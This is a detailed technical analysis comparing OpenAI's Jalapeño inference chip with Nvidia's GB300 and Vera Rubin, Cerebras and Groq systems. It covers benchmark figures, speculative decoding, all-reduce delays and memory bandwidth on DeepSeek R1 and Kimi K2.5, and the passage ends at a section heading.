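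Jalapeño's 104.3-fold lead over the GB300 shrinks the most when speculative decoding is included. SemiAnalysis's *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* lists the GB300 in the 8k/1k test at $0.135 per million tokens at 167 tokens per second per user, with each chip costing $2.31 per hour. That works out to about 4,750 tokens per second per chip, or 3,400 per kilowatt of rated power, compared with 118 in OpenAI's chart. SemiAnalysis doesn't give the decoding mode, but the results very likely use multi-token prediction, because they extend to 240 tokens per second per user with about 23 requests in progress, and single-token decoding is limited to 169. Compared with this GB300 result, Jalapeño's lead at 167 tokens per second per user is about 3.6 times, though it may be larger because of how SemiAnalysis's cost figures count chips.

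The single-token results are still worth publishing because they reflect the hardware more directly. The gain from speculative decoding depends on the quality of the draft and on the text. SemiAnalysis warns that serving programs handle acceptance rates differently, which makes multi-token results from different programs hard to compare. The benchmark also uses random prompts, on which draft tokens may be accepted more or less often than on real questions or code. Comparing the chips when only the GB300 uses speculative decoding puts Jalapeño at a disadvantage, but it shows how the two systems compared in practice in August 2026, when Nvidia's software had the feature and OpenAI's did not.

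### The source of the 2.1 in "2.1 to 4.1 times"

OpenAI's summary gives ranges of 1.5 to 1.9 for peak throughput per watt and 1.7 to 3.6 for end-to-end latency, both of which match its appendix exactly. It also gives "2.1 to 4.1 times higher performance" for highly interactive workloads. The upper end of that range matches the ratio of the times between tokens on R1. The same ratio is 2.7 for GPT-OSS and 3.8 for Kimi K2.5, so the range should start at 2.7.

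The 2.1 figure doesn't appear in the appendix or in ServeTheHome's account of the talk, and its source can't be traced. The most plausible source is the multi-token comparison on R1. For Jalapeño's 700 tokens per second to be 2.1 times as fast, the GB300 would have to reach about 333 tokens per second. SemiAnalysis's results make that believable, since a system that serves 23 requests at 240 tokens per second each should be able to serve a single user faster.

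The 2.2-fold difference in latency supports the same conclusion. If multi-token prediction left the GB300's time to first token unchanged, a total of 3.6 seconds would imply a gap between tokens of about 3.3 milliseconds for outputs averaging 922 tokens, or 3.0 milliseconds for outputs averaging 819. Those gaps would be 2.3 and 2.1 times as long as Jalapeño's.

This suggests, but doesn't confirm, that the 2.1 figure comes from the multi-token comparison. OpenAI doesn't define "performance" or "highly interactive" in this sentence, and 2.1 could equally be a ratio of throughputs at some chosen speed. If it does come from the multi-token comparison, the headline range mixes two kinds of test, and the like-for-like range is 2.7 to 4.1.

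### Could speculation make Jalapeño another 3 to 5 times faster?

OpenAI projected at Hot Chips that multi-token prediction would improve Jalapeño's latency by a further 3 to 5 times "at iso-efficiency", meaning at the same throughput per unit of power. Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI had not yet implemented speculative decoding on the chip, and that the technique usually reduces cost per token by 3 to 5 times as well.

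By the formula, the projected threefold gain needs an acceptance rate of about 0.75, and the fivefold gain needs about 0.92. This assumes seven guesses, draft turns that each take 3% of a large-model pass, and no extra time for checking. The lower rate looks realistic for predictable text, but the higher one would take an unusually good draft. Shan and colleagues point out that acceptance also shifts with the traffic over the course of a day.

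The GB300 gained less. Its end-to-end latency on R1 improved by about 1.6 times, which corresponds to a little under 2 times in decode. In SemiAnalysis's figures, the GB300 without speculation processes 6,821 tokens per second per chip at 59 tokens per second per user. Linear interpolation between the published points gives roughly 111 tokens per second per user with speculation at the same throughput per chip, which is 1.9 times as fast.

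Jalapeño might do better because OpenAI is designing for longer drafts. R1's single built-in layer was not meant to make seven guesses, and OpenAI can train a draft model to match each of its own models. OpenAI also keeps the draft model and the large model on the same chips. Shan and colleagues argue that passing guesses between separate groups of chips could take as much time as drafting saves.

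But Jalapeño's speed also means that drafting has to be faster. Three percent of a pass is 177 microseconds on the GB300, where a pass takes 5.90 milliseconds, and 43 microseconds on Jalapeño, where it takes 1.43 milliseconds. Each draft turn therefore has to be about four times faster on Jalapeño to give the same relative gain. Seven turns of 177 microseconds would nearly double the length of a round on Jalapeño and cut a 3.4-fold gain to 2.2-fold.

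OpenAI's other argument for large gains is based on memory bandwidth. One of its slides gave a ceiling for 128 chips: each user could get at most 1,000 to 2,000 tokens a second with ordinary decoding, or five times as many with speculation. OpenAI acknowledged that the real system falls well short of both ceilings, so the fivefold difference between them is weak evidence for a fivefold gain in practice.

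Even if the projected 3- to 5-fold cut in the time between tokens holds, total request time would improve by less. On R1, the time between tokens would fall to between 0.29 and 0.48 milliseconds, or 2,100 to 3,500 tokens per second, but the 0.33 seconds of prefill before the first token would stay the same. The whole request would take 0.6 to 0.8 seconds instead of 1.65, making it 2.1 to 2.8 times as fast, and prefill would account for around half of the wait.

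## Kimi K2.5: how the chip shortens the wait for each token

Kimi K2.5 is the largest of the three test models, and its results show most clearly where Jalapeño's speed comes from. With single-token prediction, OpenAI measured a minimum time between tokens of 1.44 milliseconds on Jalapeño and 5.48 milliseconds on the GB300. One user would receive 694 tokens per second on Jalapeño, 3.8 times the 182 on the GB300.

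Nearly all of this gain comes from decode. If outputs again averaged 922 tokens, decode took 1.33 of Jalapeño's 1.56 seconds and 5.05 of the GB300's 5.31. That leaves at most 0.23 seconds before the first token on Jalapeño and 0.26 on the GB300.

Jalapeño's lead is larger on R1 than on Kimi on every measure OpenAI reported, although ServeTheHome describes Kimi as showing the largest relative gap of the three models. OpenAI says the lead grew further on its own frontier models, but it published no numbers for them. It also suggests that the chip becomes more valuable as workloads get larger, but the public results don't show this trend. Jalapeño's lead in peak throughput per kilowatt falls from 1.9 times on GPT-OSS to 1.7 on R1 and 1.5 on Kimi, although the GPT-OSS comparison is with the older GB200.

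### Splitting a trillion weights over many chips

NVIDIA's model card, *Kimi-K2.5* (2026), lists 61 layers. The two main parts of each layer are attention, which compares the newest token with the earlier ones, and a feed-forward network, which then processes the result. In 60 of the layers, the feed-forward network is a mixture of 384 experts, plus one shared expert that runs for every token. A small router scores the 384 experts for each token, and only the eight highest-scoring ones run. The layer then combines the experts' outputs.

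Each expert consists of three 7,168 by 2,048 matrices, or about 44 million weights. With 384 experts in each of 60 layers, the experts hold 1.01 trillion weights, practically the whole model. Each token uses nine experts per layer, or about 24 billion weights across all the layers. Attention and the other parts bring the total to 32 billion active weights, about 3% of the model.

A trillion weights at four bits each take up 0.5 terabytes, so Kimi needs at least three Jalapeño chips to hold them. Any chips beyond that are for speed. Even if a single chip could hold the model, it would need 1.04 milliseconds to read the 16 gigabytes of active weights for one token.

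Giving each chip a few of the layers wouldn't shorten the wait for each token, because a token has to pass through the layers in order and only one chip would be reading weights at a time. Expert parallelism, which puts whole experts on different chips, works well for large batches. But the router picks only eight experts for a single token, so at most eight chips would be busy.

Tensor parallelism instead cuts the matrices into slices so that all the chips work on the same layer at once, but each chip gets only part of the result. Suppose a layer calculates 2 × 3 + 4 × 5, with the weight 2 on one chip and the weight 4 on another. One chip gets 6 and the other gets 20, and neither can go on until they have exchanged these numbers and added them to get 26. This step is called an all-reduce. *SiFAR* (Taneja, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) counts two all-reduces per layer, one after attention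 and one after the feed-forward network. For Kimi that makes 122 per token, and each one has to finish before the next step can start.

In each all-reduce, the chips exchange only 7,168 numbers per token, or 14 kilobytes at 16 bits each, which a 600 GB/s connection carries in about 0.02 microseconds. Most of the time goes into coordination, because a chip must wait for its neighbour to finish writing a result before reading it. *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference* (2026) found that this startup delay dominates for small batches, while bandwidth becomes the limit for large ones.

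In *flash-comm*, Wang, Li and Zhao (2026) timed these operations on eight B300s, the GPUs in GB300 systems. An all-reduce of one kilobyte took 3.33 microseconds. A barrier, which makes every GPU wait until all the others reach the same point, took 4.33 microseconds even though it carries no results. At 3.33 microseconds each, Kimi's 122 all-reduces would take 0.41 milliseconds per token, or 28% of Jalapeño's total.

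### Reading the weights takes about 2% of the time

OpenAI hasn't said how many chips it used for the Kimi record. A reasonable guess is 32, the largest configuration that Shan and colleagues describe for a large model. The minimum time for reading the weights is then:

32 billion weights × 0.5 bytes = 16 GB

32 chips × 15.4 TB/s = 493 TB/s

16 GB ÷ 493 TB/s = 0.032 ms

The measured time is 1.44 milliseconds, about 44 times as long. Arithmetic doesn't explain the difference either, since 32 chips running at their peak rate would finish 64 billion operations in less than a microsecond.

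The conclusion doesn't depend much on the number of chips:

| System | Combined bandwidth | Time to read 16 GB | Share of the measured time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Jalapeño chips | 123 TB/s | 0.130 ms | 9% |
| 32 Jalapeño chips | 493 TB/s | 0.032 ms | 2% |
| 128 Jalapeño chips | 1,971 TB/s | 0.008 ms | 0.6% |
| 9 GB300 packages | 72 TB/s | 0.222 ms | 4% |

The last row uses nine packages because OpenAI's throughput figure implies roughly that many if the GB300 system was serving one user. The bandwidth is scaled from the 576 TB/s that Tom's Hardware gives for a rack of 72 packages.

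Two simplifications make the estimated reading time too short, but neither matters much. If all the weights outside the experts were 16-bit numbers, 32 chips would need 0.057 milliseconds instead of 0.032. The estimate also leaves out the time to read the KV cache, but even a cache as large as Llama 3 70B's, which is 2.6 gigabytes for a prompt of this length, would add only 0.005 milliseconds.

Dividing the measured times by the model's 61 layers gives 23.6 microseconds per layer on Jalapeño and 89.8 on the GB300. Reading the layer's active weights takes about 0.5 microseconds of that on Jalapeño and 3.6 on the GB300, less than 5% of the time on each system.

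The other two models support this. GPT-OSS has 36 layers and about 5 billion active weights, while R1 has 61 layers and 37 billion.

| Model | Active weights per layer | Jalapeño, time per layer | Nvidia, time per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.14 billion | 19.2 µs | 51.9 µs (GB200) |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.61 billion | 23.4 µs | 96.7 µs (GB300) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.52 billion | 23.6 µs | 89.8 µs (GB300) |

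A layer of Kimi has almost four times as many active weights as a layer of GPT-OSS, yet it takes only 23% longer on Jalapeño. OpenAI may have used more chips for Kimi, which would hide some of the effect of the extra weights. Still, a nearly fixed time per layer, whatever its size, would produce this pattern.

Jalapeño's fast memory therefore explains very little of its lead for a single user. With the GB300's 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth per package instead of 15.4, 32 Jalapeño chips would take about 1.47 milliseconds per token instead of 1.44.

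All-reduces explain only part of the fixed time. Taneja and colleagues ran a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on Nvidia H200s with software already tuned for low latency. Going from one GPU to eight cut the time per token from 2.73 to 1.43 milliseconds, although eight times the bandwidth should have cut it to 0.34. All-reduces took 30% of the new time, or 0.43 milliseconds. Subtracting both the 0.34 and the 0.43 leaves about 0.66 milliseconds of other delays, such as waiting for memory to respond and starting each piece of work.

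### Why OpenAI's bandwidth ceiling is out of reach

The ceiling of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens per second per user that OpenAI gave for 128 chips comes from a simple formula. An engineer who writes as zartbot, in *重新设计推理芯片* ("Redesigning the inference chip"), gives it as

maximum tokens per second = number of chips × bandwidth per chip ÷ size of the model

According to Tom's Hardware, a trillion-weight model takes 0.5 terabytes and 128 chips together read more than one petabyte per second, so they could read the whole model over 2,000 times a second. That ceiling is on the low side, since 128 chips at 15.4 TB/s each would read almost two petabytes per second, or the whole model nearly 4,000 times.

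However, one user's token doesn't need the whole model. If the chips read only the active weights, the ceiling for a single user of Kimi on 128 chips would be about 123,000 tokens per second, and no system comes anywhere near that. OpenAI's ceiling, which assumes the chips read the whole model, fits a busy system better, because different users' tokens go to different experts. If the router's choices were random, a given expert would have a (1 − 8/384)¹⁰⁰, or 12%, chance of going unused in a pass with 100 tokens, so the chips would have to read about 88% of the experts. It would therefore be wrong to divide Kimi's 694 tokens per second by OpenAI's ceiling and conclude that Jalapeño reaches a third or more of the limit for a single user.

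Real systems fall short because their chips spend so much time waiting. According to zartbot, most systems built on the B300 and similar chips reach only 100 to 200 tokens per second per user on a trillion-parameter model. The usual analysis has two limits, arithmetic and memory bandwidth. Zartbot adds a third state, in which neither is fully used and the chip is waiting.

*LIMINAL* (2025) modelled the effect of such waiting on Llama 3 405B by varying the synchronization delay between chips from 0.2 to 10 microseconds. Cutting the delay below 2.5 microseconds substantially increased speed per user, and the gains grew with memory bandwidth. With memory ten times as fast as HBM3, an earlier generation than Jalapeño's HBM4, the delay became one of the main limits. At HBM3 speeds, though, spreading the model over 128 chips still helped even when they synchronized slowly.

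Fixed delays also explain OpenAI's figure of 56.1 times more throughput per kilowatt on Kimi at the GB300's top speed. At 182 tokens per second, a pass through the model can take up to 5.48 milliseconds. The GB300 needs all of that time for one user. Jalapeño needs 1.44 milliseconds, which leaves about 4 milliseconds to read the experts and caches for additional users. Reading 88% of the experts on 32 chips takes only 0.9 milliseconds. Jalapeño's published throughput at this speed works out to about four users per kilowatt, or roughly 90 users on 32 chips, who all share the same fixed delays.

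Jalapeño's advantage shrinks when each user gets slower service, because the GB300 can then spread its delays over many users too. At 100 tokens per second per user, Shan and colleagues put Jalapeño at a little over nine times the next-best chip.

Jalapeño's peak throughput on Kimi K2.5 is 12,700 tokens per second per chip. At 64 billion operations per token, that is 0.8 petaflops, or 6% of the B0's rated peak. The GB300 reaches 7% of its 15 petaflops. Attention adds some arithmetic to both figures. Richard Ho predicted in OpenAI's June announcement that Jalapeño would run the company's most important workloads "close to the hardware's theoretical limits", but the Kimi results don't show this. The memory may be much busier than the arithmetic units, but OpenAI hasn't published memory utilization.

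### How Jalapeño cuts the fixed delays

On a GPU, any core can read any part of the memory through a large shared cache. This makes programming easier, but it lengthens the path to the data and lets cores slow each other down. Zartbot estimates that a read from a distant part of the cache takes almost 400 extra clock cycles on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. GPUs normally hide such delays by switching to other work while they wait, but with only one user on the system, there is little other work.

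Jalapeño has 64 core slices, each paired with its own slice of the memory. If the software places the weights and the KV cache well, most of the data each core needs is nearby. This short path matters for Kimi because each read is so brief. When the active weights of one layer are divided across all the slices of 32 chips, each slice has only 128 kilobytes to read, which takes about half a microsecond. If the data took a microsecond to start arriving, that delay would be twice as long as the read itself.

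The cores still have to combine their partial results, both within a chip and between chips. Jalapeño has a separate on-chip network for these collective operations, so they don't queue behind other traffic. A second, more flexible network handles everything else, including access to other chips.

The cores also execute instructions out of order, as those in ordinary computer processors do. When one instruction is waiting for data, the core can run a later one whose data has already arrived. Each core has a small cache that fills automatically, whereas most AI chips have local memory that the program must fill and empty explicitly. Shan and colleagues say that OpenAI chose caches partly to avoid the barriers that explicit management requires.

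Splitting a model over many chips also makes the pieces narrow, which can leave part of each chip unused. An expert in Kimi is 2,048 columns wide, so each of 32 chips gets 64 columns. Jalapeño multiplies matrices with a systolic array, a grid of arithmetic units that holds the weights in place while the inputs flow through it. A grid 128 columns wide would be half empty with only 64 columns. Shan and colleagues report that Jalapeño supports smaller shapes than Google's TPU, so less of the grid is wasted, but they don't give the dimensions.

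Launching programs on the chip also takes time. These programs, called kernels, typically each do one step, such as a matrix multiplication, and in a conventional setup the host computer launches them one after another. If a layer needed ten kernels and each launch took two microseconds, launching alone would take 20 microseconds, most of the 23.6 that Jalapeño takes to run a whole layer of Kimi. OpenAI instead uses a single large kernel, nicknamed "gigakernel", which loops on the chip and produces token after token with little involvement from the host.

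The design keeps the most urgent traffic between chips within one rack. Each of the rack's 128 chips connects to the same six switches at a combined 600 GB/s, so any chip can reach any other through a single switch. A slower network of 200 GB/s per chip joins 16 racks into a domain of 2,048 chips. Tensor parallelism, which needs two all-reduces per layer, suits the network within the rack, while expert parallelism can use the wider one. Kimi fits easily into one rack, so this test provides little evidence of how well the larger network performs.

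OpenAI hasn't published measurements with any of these features turned off, so it's impossible to say how much each one contributes to the 3.8-fold gain. Nvidia's customers can also use some of them. Large fused kernels already exist for GPUs, and Taneja and colleagues started with one, then removed barriers from the all-reduces. This raised speed by another 18.6% on Llama 3.1 8B and 13.1% on a 397-billion-weight model. Wang and colleagues used a related method on B300s to cut the time per token by 1.7% to 6.8%. Software can therefore narrow Jalapeño's lead, but gains of this size are far from closing it, and software can't shorten the physical path between a GPU's cores and its memory.

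### The price is harder programming

Prefetching means requesting data before the program needs it, so that the data is in the core's cache on time. A request sent too late stalls the core, and one sent too early may push useful data out of the cache. TechInsights points out that explicit, software-managed transfers are more predictable. On Kimi, a one-microsecond stall in every layer would add 4% to the time between tokens.

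The best prefetching pattern depends on the shapes of the matrices, so a kernel that works well for one model may work badly for another. OpenAI says that each new model family still needs new kernels and its own optimizations. Shan and colleagues compare the kernels to assembly code, the lowest-level form of programming, and say that some are about 3,000 lines long.

OpenAI uses its coding agent, Codex, to write much of this code. Engineers describe where the data sits and how the cores communicate, and Codex searches for a fast way to arrange the work. It can test ideas on a simulator that comes within 5% of the real chip's measured performance. With Codex, the team got all three test models running fast within two months, although none of them was in the original production plan.

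Kimi may have been easier to add than its size suggests, because it uses multi-head latent attention, the same compressed form of attention as R1. OpenAI had no Jalapeño kernels for this kind of attention until it started testing R1, and Shan and colleagues report that Codex wrote them without help from the kernel engineers. Some of that work could presumably carry over to Kimi.

OpenAI also reports that AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than its human experts' versions on selected attention and mixture-of-experts blocks of GPT-OSS. The whole model gains less. If those blocks took half of the running time, the model would run only 1.2 to 1.3 times faster. OpenAI chose the blocks, and it doesn't say how long the experts had worked on their versions. The chip had been in the laboratory for only about three months, so the human code may have been far from its best.

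Shan and colleagues call the software "already proven", while TechInsights considers its maturity a weak point. The pace of the work supports Shan and colleagues' optimism about adding new models. But "proven" is too strong for software that has run three public models on engineering samples, in a test that never reuses a cached prompt or continues a conversation.

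## Vera Rubin, Cerebras and Groq: how Jalapeño compares with other fast systems

OpenAI compared Jalapeño with the GB200 and GB300, both from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Blackwell's successor, Vera Rubin, had just started shipping when the results came out, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s Jalapeno chip outperformed the GB300 on power and speed*. Shan and colleagues admire Jalapeño but call the comparison somewhat incomplete and unfair, because Vera Rubin also uses HBM4 and they would expect a new custom chip to beat Blackwell. They also expect Jalapeño's production to ramp up only gradually over 2027, and by then its main competitor will be Vera Rubin.

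A Vera Rubin NVL72 rack holds 72 Rubin GPUs. The table compares one Rubin package, set to draw 1,800 watts, with one Jalapeño. The Rubin figures come from Shan and colleagues and from *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026), another SemiAnalysis article.

| | Jalapeño | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 700 W | 1,800 W |
| Memory | 232 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 15.4 TB/s | about 22 TB/s |
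| 4-bit arithmetic | 13.4 petaflops | 35 petaflops |
| Bandwidth per kilowatt | 22 TB/s | 12 TB/s |
| Arithmetic per kilowatt | 19 petaflops | 19 petaflops |

Jalapeño has almost twice Vera Rubin's bandwidth per kilowatt, and the two are about equal in arithmetic. But bandwidth accounted for very little of Jalapeño's lead for a single user on Kimi K2.5, where fixed delays took up most of the time. Rubin removes some of those delays. Its GPUs need fewer messages to pass data to each other, and a kernel can start on the finished parts of the previous kernel's work without waiting for the rest. Ibarra and colleagues doubt that Rubin's memory responds any faster than Blackwell's.

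### Jalapeño against the first Vera Rubin results

The cloud company CoreWeave published the first measured Vera Rubin results in July 2026. It ran DeepSeek R1 with multi-token prediction and separate GPUs for prefill and decode, and reported ten times as many tokens per megawatt as a GB200. The test used 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens, as OpenAI's test did.

The tenfold gain is over a GB200 running 2025 software, at about 150 tokens per second per user. Ibarra and colleagues compared Vera Rubin with GB300 results from the same month and found a smaller lead:

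| Speed per user | Vera Rubin's lead over GB300, output tokens per megawatt |
|---|---|
| up to 100 tokens/s | about 2 times |
| around 200 tokens/s | about 4 times |
| 300 tokens/s | 5.4 times |
| 350 tokens/s | the GB300 can't reach this speed |

The 5.4-fold difference comes from the very end of the GB300's curve. At that speed, Vera Rubin produced 96,446 output tokens per second per megawatt, so the GB300 produced about 17,900. That works out to 60 users per megawatt, or 17 kilowatts per user. Eight GB300 packages need roughly that much power, so the GB300 system was probably serving one user.

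These results also help explain the 2.1 in OpenAI's "2.1 to 4.1 times". With multi-token prediction, the GB300's top speed on R1 is between 300 and 350 tokens per second. Jalapeño's 700 is 2.0 to 2.3 times that.

Vera Rubin's top speed is harder to determine. At 350 tokens per second per user, it produced 70,703 output tokens per second per megawatt, or about 5 kilowatts per user. That is less than the data-centre power allotted to two Rubin packages, and R1's weights alone don't fit in one. Several users must therefore have been sharing the GPUs, and a user alone on the system should get more than 350 tokens per second. So Jalapeño was at most twice as fast as Vera Rubin for a single user, though only Vera Rubin had the help of multi-token prediction.

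Shan and colleagues answer their own objection by comparing Jalapeño's August results with these July ones. Jalapeño produces more output tokens per megawatt, again without multi-token prediction. They show the lead in a chart but don't give a single multiple for it.

Jalapeño and Vera Rubin produce almost the same number of tokens per dollar, so if Jalapeño produces more per megawatt, each megawatt of it must cost more to own. This is plausible because low-power chips mean more chips and more memory per megawatt. This tradeoff suits a company that has plenty of money but is short of electricity. Shan and colleagues expect speculative decoding to give Jalapeño a cost advantage later.

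The comparison depends on the assumption that the two chips' software was about equally immature, which the timelines support. Rubin's design went to the factory in October 2025 and Jalapeño's in November. CoreWeave got its first rack running in early June and published in late July, while OpenAI had spent about three months with working chips by late August.

In other ways the two systems were at different stages. Rubin can run kernels written for Blackwell, so its engineers started with software that others had already tuned, while OpenAI started from scratch, which makes Jalapeño's result more impressive. But CoreWeave used a pre-production Rubin rack, and Jalapeño's results came a month later, when its throughput at some speeds was doubling in under two weeks.

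Early results also go out of date as software improves. At 150 tokens per second per user, Vera Rubin's lead was tenfold over the GB200 with 2025 software but only two- to fourfold over the GB300 in July 2026. The GB300 is a better chip than the GB200, but much of the narrowing comes from a year of software work. If Vera Rubin improves in the same way, Jalapeño will need its own planned gains to stay ahead.

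### What Vera Rubin's tenfold gain on MLPerf means

Vera Rubin now has results on much harder tests from MLPerf, a series of benchmarks run by the industry consortium MLCommons. *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (Schilling, 2026) reports that Vera Rubin made its debut in the MLPerf Inference benchmark in September 2026. In November, Nvidia published results from a newer benchmark in the series, MLPerf Endpoints.

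MLPerf Endpoints sends recorded coding and business tasks to a model through the same kind of interface that customers use. NVIDIA (2026) reports that the median context is about 30,000 tokens for the model's first response and about 200,000 by its 300th. The benchmark compares the model's tool calls with reference values during the speed runs, and a separate coding test checks that the model can still solve whole problems.

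Nvidia's main result is for Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights:

| | Vera Rubin | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 32 | 48 |
| Requests in progress | 1,024 | 48 |
| Speed per user | 50.4 tokens/s | 56.2 tokens/s |
| Time to first token (90% of requests were faster) | 4.7 s | 2.3 s |
| Total throughput | 41,414 tokens/s | 2,210 tokens/s |
| Power | 100.9 kW | 60 kW |
| Throughput per kilowatt | 410 tokens/s | 37 tokens/s |

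The last row gives a factor of 11, which Nvidia reports as "over 10x". MLCommons has verified the GB300 result, but the Vera Rubin result is provisional and could change in review.

The slower system was again close to its limit. The GB300 had one request in progress per GPU, while Vera Rubin had 32. The benchmark's stepped results may also have put the GB300 at a disadvantage, because they include only operating points that someone has tested (MLCommons, 2026). The requirement here was at least 50 tokens per second per user, and the GB300's figure comes from a run at 56.2. The comparison leaves out any additional users it could have served at exactly 50.

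The GB300's power figure has the opposite effect. Sixty kilowatts for 48 GPUs is 1,250 watts each, less than the 1,400-watt rating of the package alone. Vera Rubin's figure works out to 3,150 watts per GPU. Vera Rubin's lead would be about 19 times if the GB300 figure were 2,120 watts per chip, as SemiAnalysis's data imply.

Vera Rubin's 11 and the 104 that OpenAI reported for Jalapeño on R1 are both gains over the GB300 in throughput per kilowatt, but they were measured too differently to compare directly. OpenAI measured at 169 tokens per second per user, the highest speed the GB300 could reach in that test, while Nvidia measured at about 50. OpenAI's requests were single prompts of random tokens, and its model was older and smaller than Nvidia's. OpenAI also counted input tokens and divided by the package rating, while Nvidia divided by the power provisioned for the system. Nvidia's throughput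 almost certainly excludes input, because 1,024 requests at 50.4 tokens per second each would produce at most 51,600 output tokens per second, and the long prompts would add far more.

OpenAI and Nvidia define speed per user differently. OpenAI's figure is the inverse of the time between tokens. Nvidia uses "end-to-end" interactivity, which, judging by its name, also includes the wait for the first token.

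Vera Rubin delivers 2 to 11 times the performance of the same GB300 in the results above. Pulse 2.0's *NVIDIA* reports that Nvidia has claimed a larger gain of up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt on agent workloads.

Jalapeño has no published result on this kind of test. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026), Nvidia's own summary, compares Vera Rubin only with the GB300 and mentions no Jalapeño entry. Koparkar also says that Vera Rubin leads on two independent agent benchmarks, including SemiAnalysis's AgentX. MLPerf Endpoints accepts results all year, so OpenAI wouldn't have to wait for a particular round. OpenAI's August figures appear to be the only public benchmark results for Jalapeño so far.

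### How much of Jalapeño's lead is hardware?

TileRT, the program that cuts the delay between steps on a GPU, offers a way to estimate this. *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs* (Shan, Nishball and Quilici, 2026) reports tests of TileRT on a server with eight Blackwell B200 GPUs.

The test model was GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai. With 4-bit weights, the GPUs must read about 21 gigabytes for each token. Eight B200s can read a combined 64 terabytes per second, so in theory they could produce about 3,000 tokens per second for one user. With 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens, the highest speed SemiAnalysis had recorded on any GPU with ordinary software was 181 tokens per second, even with multi-token prediction.

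Ordinary serving programs run a model as thousands of separate kernels, each of which writes its intermediate results to main memory for the next to read. TileRT instead compiles all of decode into one program that stays on the GPUs. Different parts of each GPU fetch data, calculate and communicate at the same time, and intermediate results stay on the chip where possible. TileRT also assigns different jobs to whole GPUs. In GLM-5.1's attention layers, one GPU selects the relevant earlier tokens and the other seven compute the attention.

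TileRT reached 340 tokens per second, 1.9 times the previous record on the same test, even though TileRT used 8-bit weights, which take twice as long to read as 4-bit weights. The best earlier result with 8-bit weights was 114 tokens per second, a third of TileRT's speed.

OpenAI's "gigakernel" for Jalapeño works on the same principle, so part of the chip's lead must come from software techniques that GPUs can also use. If TileRT's 1.9-fold gain carried over to the GB300 in OpenAI's R1 test, the GB300 would go from 169 to 321 tokens per second, and Jalapeño's lead would shrink from 4.1 times to 2.2. Software would then account for about one of the two doublings that make up the lead.

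TileRT's gain would probably be smaller on R1, though. With multi-token prediction and prompts of 8,000 tokens, the GB300 exceeds 300 tokens per second on R1 but reached only 181 on GLM-5.1, although both models use roughly 40 billion weights per token. Ordinary software was probably less well tuned for GLM-5.1 than for R1, which would make TileRT's gain look larger. Nvidia's engineers tuned R1 for speed in 2025 and got 368 tokens per second from eight B200s with prompts of 1,000 tokens. TileRT reaches 494 on GLM-5.1 with prompts of the same length, only a third more.

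TileRT also handles only one request at a time on each server, a severe limitation that Jalapeño doesn't share. At 340 tokens per second, TileRT processes 160 input and output tokens per second per GPU. Jalapeño's throughput per chip is about as low when it serves one user. On R1, one request every 1.65 seconds comes to about 5,000 tokens per second, or 160 per chip if OpenAI used 32 chips. But Jalapeño can serve more users at once by giving each a lower speed. At 169 tokens per second per user, it processes about 8,600 tokens per second per chip. No published TileRT result shows anything similar, so the case for Jalapeño's hardware is stronger for serving many users quickly than for serving one user at top speed.

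TileRT also takes work to extend. It supports only a few models, and a change in a model's attention or expert selection can invalidate much of the compiled program. Xiaomi and Z.ai nevertheless use it for paid high-speed services on GPUs they already had.

### Keeping the whole model on the chip

Cerebras and Groq chips get their speed differently, by holding the model in SRAM, which is memory on the same silicon as the arithmetic units. Data from HBM takes longer to arrive and has to pass through a limited number of connections.

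Cerebras makes each chip from an entire silicon wafer. Its CS-3 system has about 900,000 cores, 44 gigabytes of SRAM and 21 petabytes per second of memory bandwidth, according to Shan, Nishball and Quilici. That is more than ten times the bandwidth of a full rack of 128 Jalapeño chips, but the rack holds almost 700 times as much data.

Groq's chips are much smaller. Nvidia acquired the technology and now sells it as Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 chips with 128 gigabytes of SRAM between them. That is only half a gigabyte per chip, so even a modest model has to be spread over many chips, and the speed of the whole system depends on how quickly they can exchange small results. Peddie, in *Groq 3 LPX accelerates agentic inference*, expresses the time for one transfer as

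transfer time = *A* + *N* / *B*

where *A* is the delay before the first bit arrives, *N* the amount of data and *B* the bandwidth of the link. *A* is the same startup delay that dominates small all-reduces on GPUs.

Groq's design reduces *A* by having a compiler decide, before the model runs, what each chip will do on every clock cycle and when each piece of data will cross each link. According to NVIDIA, this means a chip doesn't have to check whether its neighbour is ready or wait for a link to become free. It also sends results in 320-byte pieces as it calculates them, so the transfer starts long before the matrix multiplication ends.

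Jalapeño targets the same delays with less drastic methods. Its cores still schedule their own instructions at run time, so it keeps more of an ordinary processor's flexibility but probably removes less of the delay.

On-chip memory provides less capacity. The next table shows the hardware needed just to hold each of three models. It assumes 16-bit weights for Google's Gemma 4 31B and 4-bit weights for the two Kimi models, plus a quarter of a bit per weight for the scaling factors that 4-bit formats like these need.

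| Model | Size | Cerebras wafers | Groq 3 LPX racks | Jalapeño chips | Rubin packages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 62 GB | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 531 GB | 13 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Kimi K3 | 1,488 GB | 34 | 12 | 7 | 6 |

Users' conversations also take up memory. The KV cache for a single 131,000-token conversation with Llama 3 70B takes 42.9 gigabytes, which would fill almost a whole wafer. Adding users costs an operator more with SRAM systems than with HBM systems, and the operator has to buy a lot of hardware before serving the first user.

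Nvidia pairs Groq 3 LPX with Vera Rubin in three arrangements. In the first, Vera Rubin does prefill and Groq does decode. In the second, Vera Rubin handles attention and stores the KV cache, and the Groq chips run only the feed-forward networks. In the third, Groq runs a small draft model and Vera Rubin checks its predictions. OpenAI instead does everything on one kind of chip. Peddie thinks the larger tests still ahead for Groq 3 LPX are its deployment cost, the range of models it can run and its integration with Vera Rubin.

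### Are Cerebras and Groq faster than Jalapeño?

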